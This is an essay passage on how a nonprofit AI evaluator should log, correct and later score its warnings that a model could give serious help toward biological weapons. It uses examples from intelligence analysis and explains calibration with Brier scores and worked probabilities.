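The nonprofit should keep a public list of its warnings. Each entry would give the date, the exact model version, the probability, the action requested, the developer's response and what people later learned. The list should also include tests that led to no warning.

Suppose a biologist on the appeal panel finds that five answers the nonprofit had marked as right were wrong. The score falls from 83 to 78, and the 95% confidence interval now runs from about 69% to 85%, so it is no longer entirely above the threshold. The correction might read:

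> On November 16 we reported that this model answered 83 of our 100 questions correctly. The correct figure is 78, because we marked five wrong answers as right. The score is still above our threshold of 70, but we are less sure that the model's true ability is above it. We have lowered our estimate of the danger from about 50% to about 40%. We still ask for the delay. We found the error on November 25 and have sent this correction to everyone who received the warning.

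The nonprofit should publish a correction as prominently as the warning itself. Correcting a mistake hurts its reputation a little, but much less than having the developer find the mistake first. If the correction removes the grounds for requesting a delay, the nonprofit should withdraw the request the same day.

When the release date for a withheld detail arrives, the nonprofit should either publish the detail or explain why it needs more time and give a new date. The harmless questions are the most useful to release, because outside biologists can then judge whether the original warning was reasonable. If the questions turn out to be poor, the nonprofit should add that to its list.

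### Scoring a warning that worked

If the developer fixes the model and nobody uses it to make a weapon, the warning may look like a false alarm, as Britain's 1961 assessment about Kuwait did. Cynthia Grabo writes in *Warning Intelligence* that people rarely notice such successes, because "a non-event attracts no attention" and analysts can seldom prove that a warning averted a disaster.

An AI evaluator can avoid much of this problem by choosing its claim carefully. "This model can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon" is a claim about a file, and its truth doesn't depend on what anyone does with the file. The developer or the regulator should therefore keep a secure copy of the version the nonprofit tested, so someone can check the claim later with a better method.

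| What people learn later | How to score the warning |
|---|---|
| A better test of the saved copy finds the dangerous ability | Correct, even if no harm followed |
| A better test of the saved copy doesn't find it | Probably a false alarm, even if the developer agreed to the delay |
| Nobody kept a copy, and no harm followed | Unresolved |

The absence of an attack is only weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Suppose the developer releases the model unchanged, and a dangerous model has a 10% chance of leading to a visible attack within a year. A year without one should lower the nonprofit's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous only from 51% to about 49%.

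Counting right and wrong verdicts is also misleading when danger is rare. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office man who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every prediction of war. He claimed he was "only wrong twice," but those mistakes were the world wars.

The same thing would happen with the 1,000 models in the earlier example, of which 50 are dangerous. The nonprofit's test gives the right verdict on 952 models, only two more than someone would get right by calling every model harmless.

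A better measure is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting each dangerous model as 1 and each harmless one as 0. Lower scores are better. The person who always forecasts a 0% chance of danger scores 0.050. If the nonprofit forecasts 51% for each model its test flags and 1% for the others, it scores about 0.029.

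A small evaluator may issue only ten warnings in several years. If it gave each a 50% chance of being right, about five should prove correct. If those estimates were sound, two or fewer would be correct only about 5% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to trust its next 50% estimate less. Four correct warnings would give no reason to do so.
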